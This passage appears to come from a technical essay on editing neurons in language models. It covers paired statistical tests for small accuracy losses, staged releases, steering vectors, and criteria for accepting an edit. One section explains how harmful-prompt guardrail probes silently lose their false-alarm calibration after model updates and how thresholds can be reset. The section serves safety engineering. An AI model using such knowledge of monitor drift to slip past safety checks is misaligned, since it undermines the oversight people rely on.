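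A threshold can stop working even when the AUC is stable. If an edit raises every prompt's score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same because the order of the prompts does, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the models with updated public versions. The share flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18.

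A neuron edit could plausibly make a classifier flag more harmless prompts without changing its AUC. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and a group of neurons normally lowers every prompt's score by 1.3 standard deviations. Deleting the group would raise the share of harmless prompts flagged at the same threshold from 1% to about 15%.

These problems are fairly easy to repair when someone looks for them. Duan ran the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. Passing the new activations through this map before the old probe repaired all 111 damaged cases in the repair experiment. But Shire and Kim found that one version of such a map left the false alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases they tried, so the threshold needs a separate correction. In their first set of updates,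 resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

Resetting the threshold controls only false alarms. The team has to run the monitor on labelled harmful prompts to find out whether it still catches them. All this evidence comes from fine-tuning, compression and new model versions, so it doesn't show how often small neuron edits cause the same problems.

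### How large a loss can go unnoticed

Reports of edits often end with the finding that ordinary benchmarks showed no detectable regression, as with the Gemma 4 edits. This finding is more reassuring when the benchmarks could have detected a small loss.

Suppose an unedited model has a true accuracy of 80% and answers 500 questions, then another 500 of the same kind. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

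$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} = 0.025,$$

or 2.5 percentage points. Chance alone therefore produces differences of up to about 5 points in 95% of such comparisons. If the model had really lost 3 points between the two tests, the comparison would fail to detect it nearly four times in five.

Giving both models the same questions makes the test more sensitive, because a question that is easy or hard for both no longer adds noise. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the original model answers correctly, $c$ the number that only the edited model does, and $n$ the total. The loss and its standard error are

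$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

Suppose the original model gets 400 of 500 questions right. After the edit, it gets 25 of those wrong and 10 of the others right, so accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. The loss is 3 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points and a 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.3 points. If the edit had no overall effect on accuracy, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur less than 2% of the time. The paired test can detect this loss because both models answer the same questions. If they had answered different questions, a 3-point loss would be well within the noise.

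More questions narrow the interval further. The table assumes that the two models continue to disagree on 7% of questions.

| Questions per model | 95% margin, different questions | 95% margin, same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±5.0 points | ±2.3 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.5 points | ±1.2 points |
| 8,000 | ±1.2 points | ±0.6 points |

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the margin. If the models sample their words at random, even the unedited model will give different answers to some questions when it is run again, so it should answer the set twice as a control. Measuring an interaction between two edits takes more data, because it combines four scores. With a separate set of 500 questions for each version of the model, the margin is about ±7 points, which the 8-point interaction in the earlier example would barely exceed.

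It is better to set the largest acceptable loss before the test and accept the edit only if the confidence interval rules out a larger one. For a limit of 1 percentage point, this takes about 2,700 paired questions even if the measured loss is zero. An overall score can still hide a large loss on one topic. If an edit halves accuracy on a topic that makes up 4% of the questions, total accuracy falls only from 80% to 78.4%. The test therefore needs enough questions on the topics the edit is most likely to affect to measure each one separately.

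### Ways to limit the damage

A reversible edit limits how long a mistake lasts. The original columns of ten neurons in Llama 3.1 8B contain only 40,960 numbers, so they are easy to store and restore. But if someone fine-tunes the model after the edit, other weights may adapt to it, and restoring the columns will no longer bring back the old behaviour.

Weakening a group in small steps limits how much each edit can change. An editor can scale the group to 0.9, 0.7 and then 0.5 of its normal strength, measure the fault and the side effects each time, and stop at the smallest reduction that fixes the fault. This works well when the behaviour changes gradually. If other parts of the model can compensate for the group, or if the behaviour changes only past a threshold, small reductions may do nothing until a slightly larger one does too much.

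A staged release limits how many people are exposed to an unknown failure. In the first stage, the original and edited models can both answer real requests while users see only the original's answers. The team can then move a small share of users to the edited model and increase that share if nothing goes wrong. This tests the edited model on realistic inputs, but 10,000 requests without a failure still can't rule out a failure rate below about 0.03%. Some harms also take longer than a trial to appear.

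A steering vector is often a safer first choice than a weight edit. A developer adds this fixed vector to the activations while the model runs, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, and so can switch it on for some requests and off for others. But steering requires access to the running model and can affect other concepts that share the vector's direction.

Ordinary fine-tuning is the stronger option when there are good examples of the desired behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods substantially reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger, while largely preserving general ability. No results for neuron editing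 are comparably broad. But Duan's results show that fine-tuning often leaves monitors out of date.

### Models trained to keep functions apart

Developers could also make later edits safer by choosing during training which neurons will perform a function. Gradient routing does this by restricting which weights each training example may update. If examples about dangerous chemistry update only one block of neurons, a developer can later delete that block.

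Boglioni and colleagues used the same idea in *LACUNA*, where a simple method could remove the planted details once it was limited to the right weights. But someone has to label the data and choose the weights before training. The restriction also can't guarantee that related knowledge from unlabelled text stays out of the rest of the model, and it doesn't help with models that are already trained.

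Training a weight-sparse transformer forces most of its weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections for an editor to check. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* found small circuits for several simple tasks, often with neurons that stood for recognizable concepts. However, the sparse models were less capable than dense models of the same size. In 2025, scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without making them harder to interpret was still difficult.

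Less drastic training choices may also matter, such as using dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. Pochinkov and Schoots recorded the largest gap between the loss on code and the loss on general text during deletion. It was 59.6 points for OPT-1.3B, which was trained with dropout, and 46.2 for Pythia-1.4B, which was not. They had expected dropout to spread functions out and make them harder to separate. The models differ in other ways too, so testing whether dropout was responsible would require two otherwise identical models.

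### When to edit and when to stop

Editors can't realistically wait until someone fully understands a group, so they will have to decide on the basis of tests, with an incomplete explanation of what they are changing. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team historically aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it has moved towards safety work that can help now or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of detail. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues reported a similar change at Google DeepMind.

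An edit to a partly understood group is defensible if it meets all of these conditions:

- The fault matters, and a prompt, a steering vector or a short fine-tuning run can't fix it as well.
- The edit clearly beats several random edits of the same size and kind on new prompts.
- Paired tests rule out a loss larger than the limit the team set beforehand, both overall and in neighbouring abilities.
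- No category of safety test gets worse, and the team has checked its monitors and reset their thresholds.
- The team has tested the edit together with all the others in the same release and can switch it off quickly.

The team should abandon the edit if the benefit disappears on reworded prompts or if one failure replaces another. Needing more neurons or a stronger intervention for each new example is also a bad sign, because each addition has its own side effects. A higher average score elsewhere does not make up for a weakened safeguard.

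The risk of rare but serious failures is the strictest limit on editing partly understood groups. To show with 95% confidence that an edit causes a particular failure in fewer than one request in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 representative tests without that failure. If even one such failure would be unacceptable, and the team can neither run that many tests nor block the failure another way, it should not edit the group.
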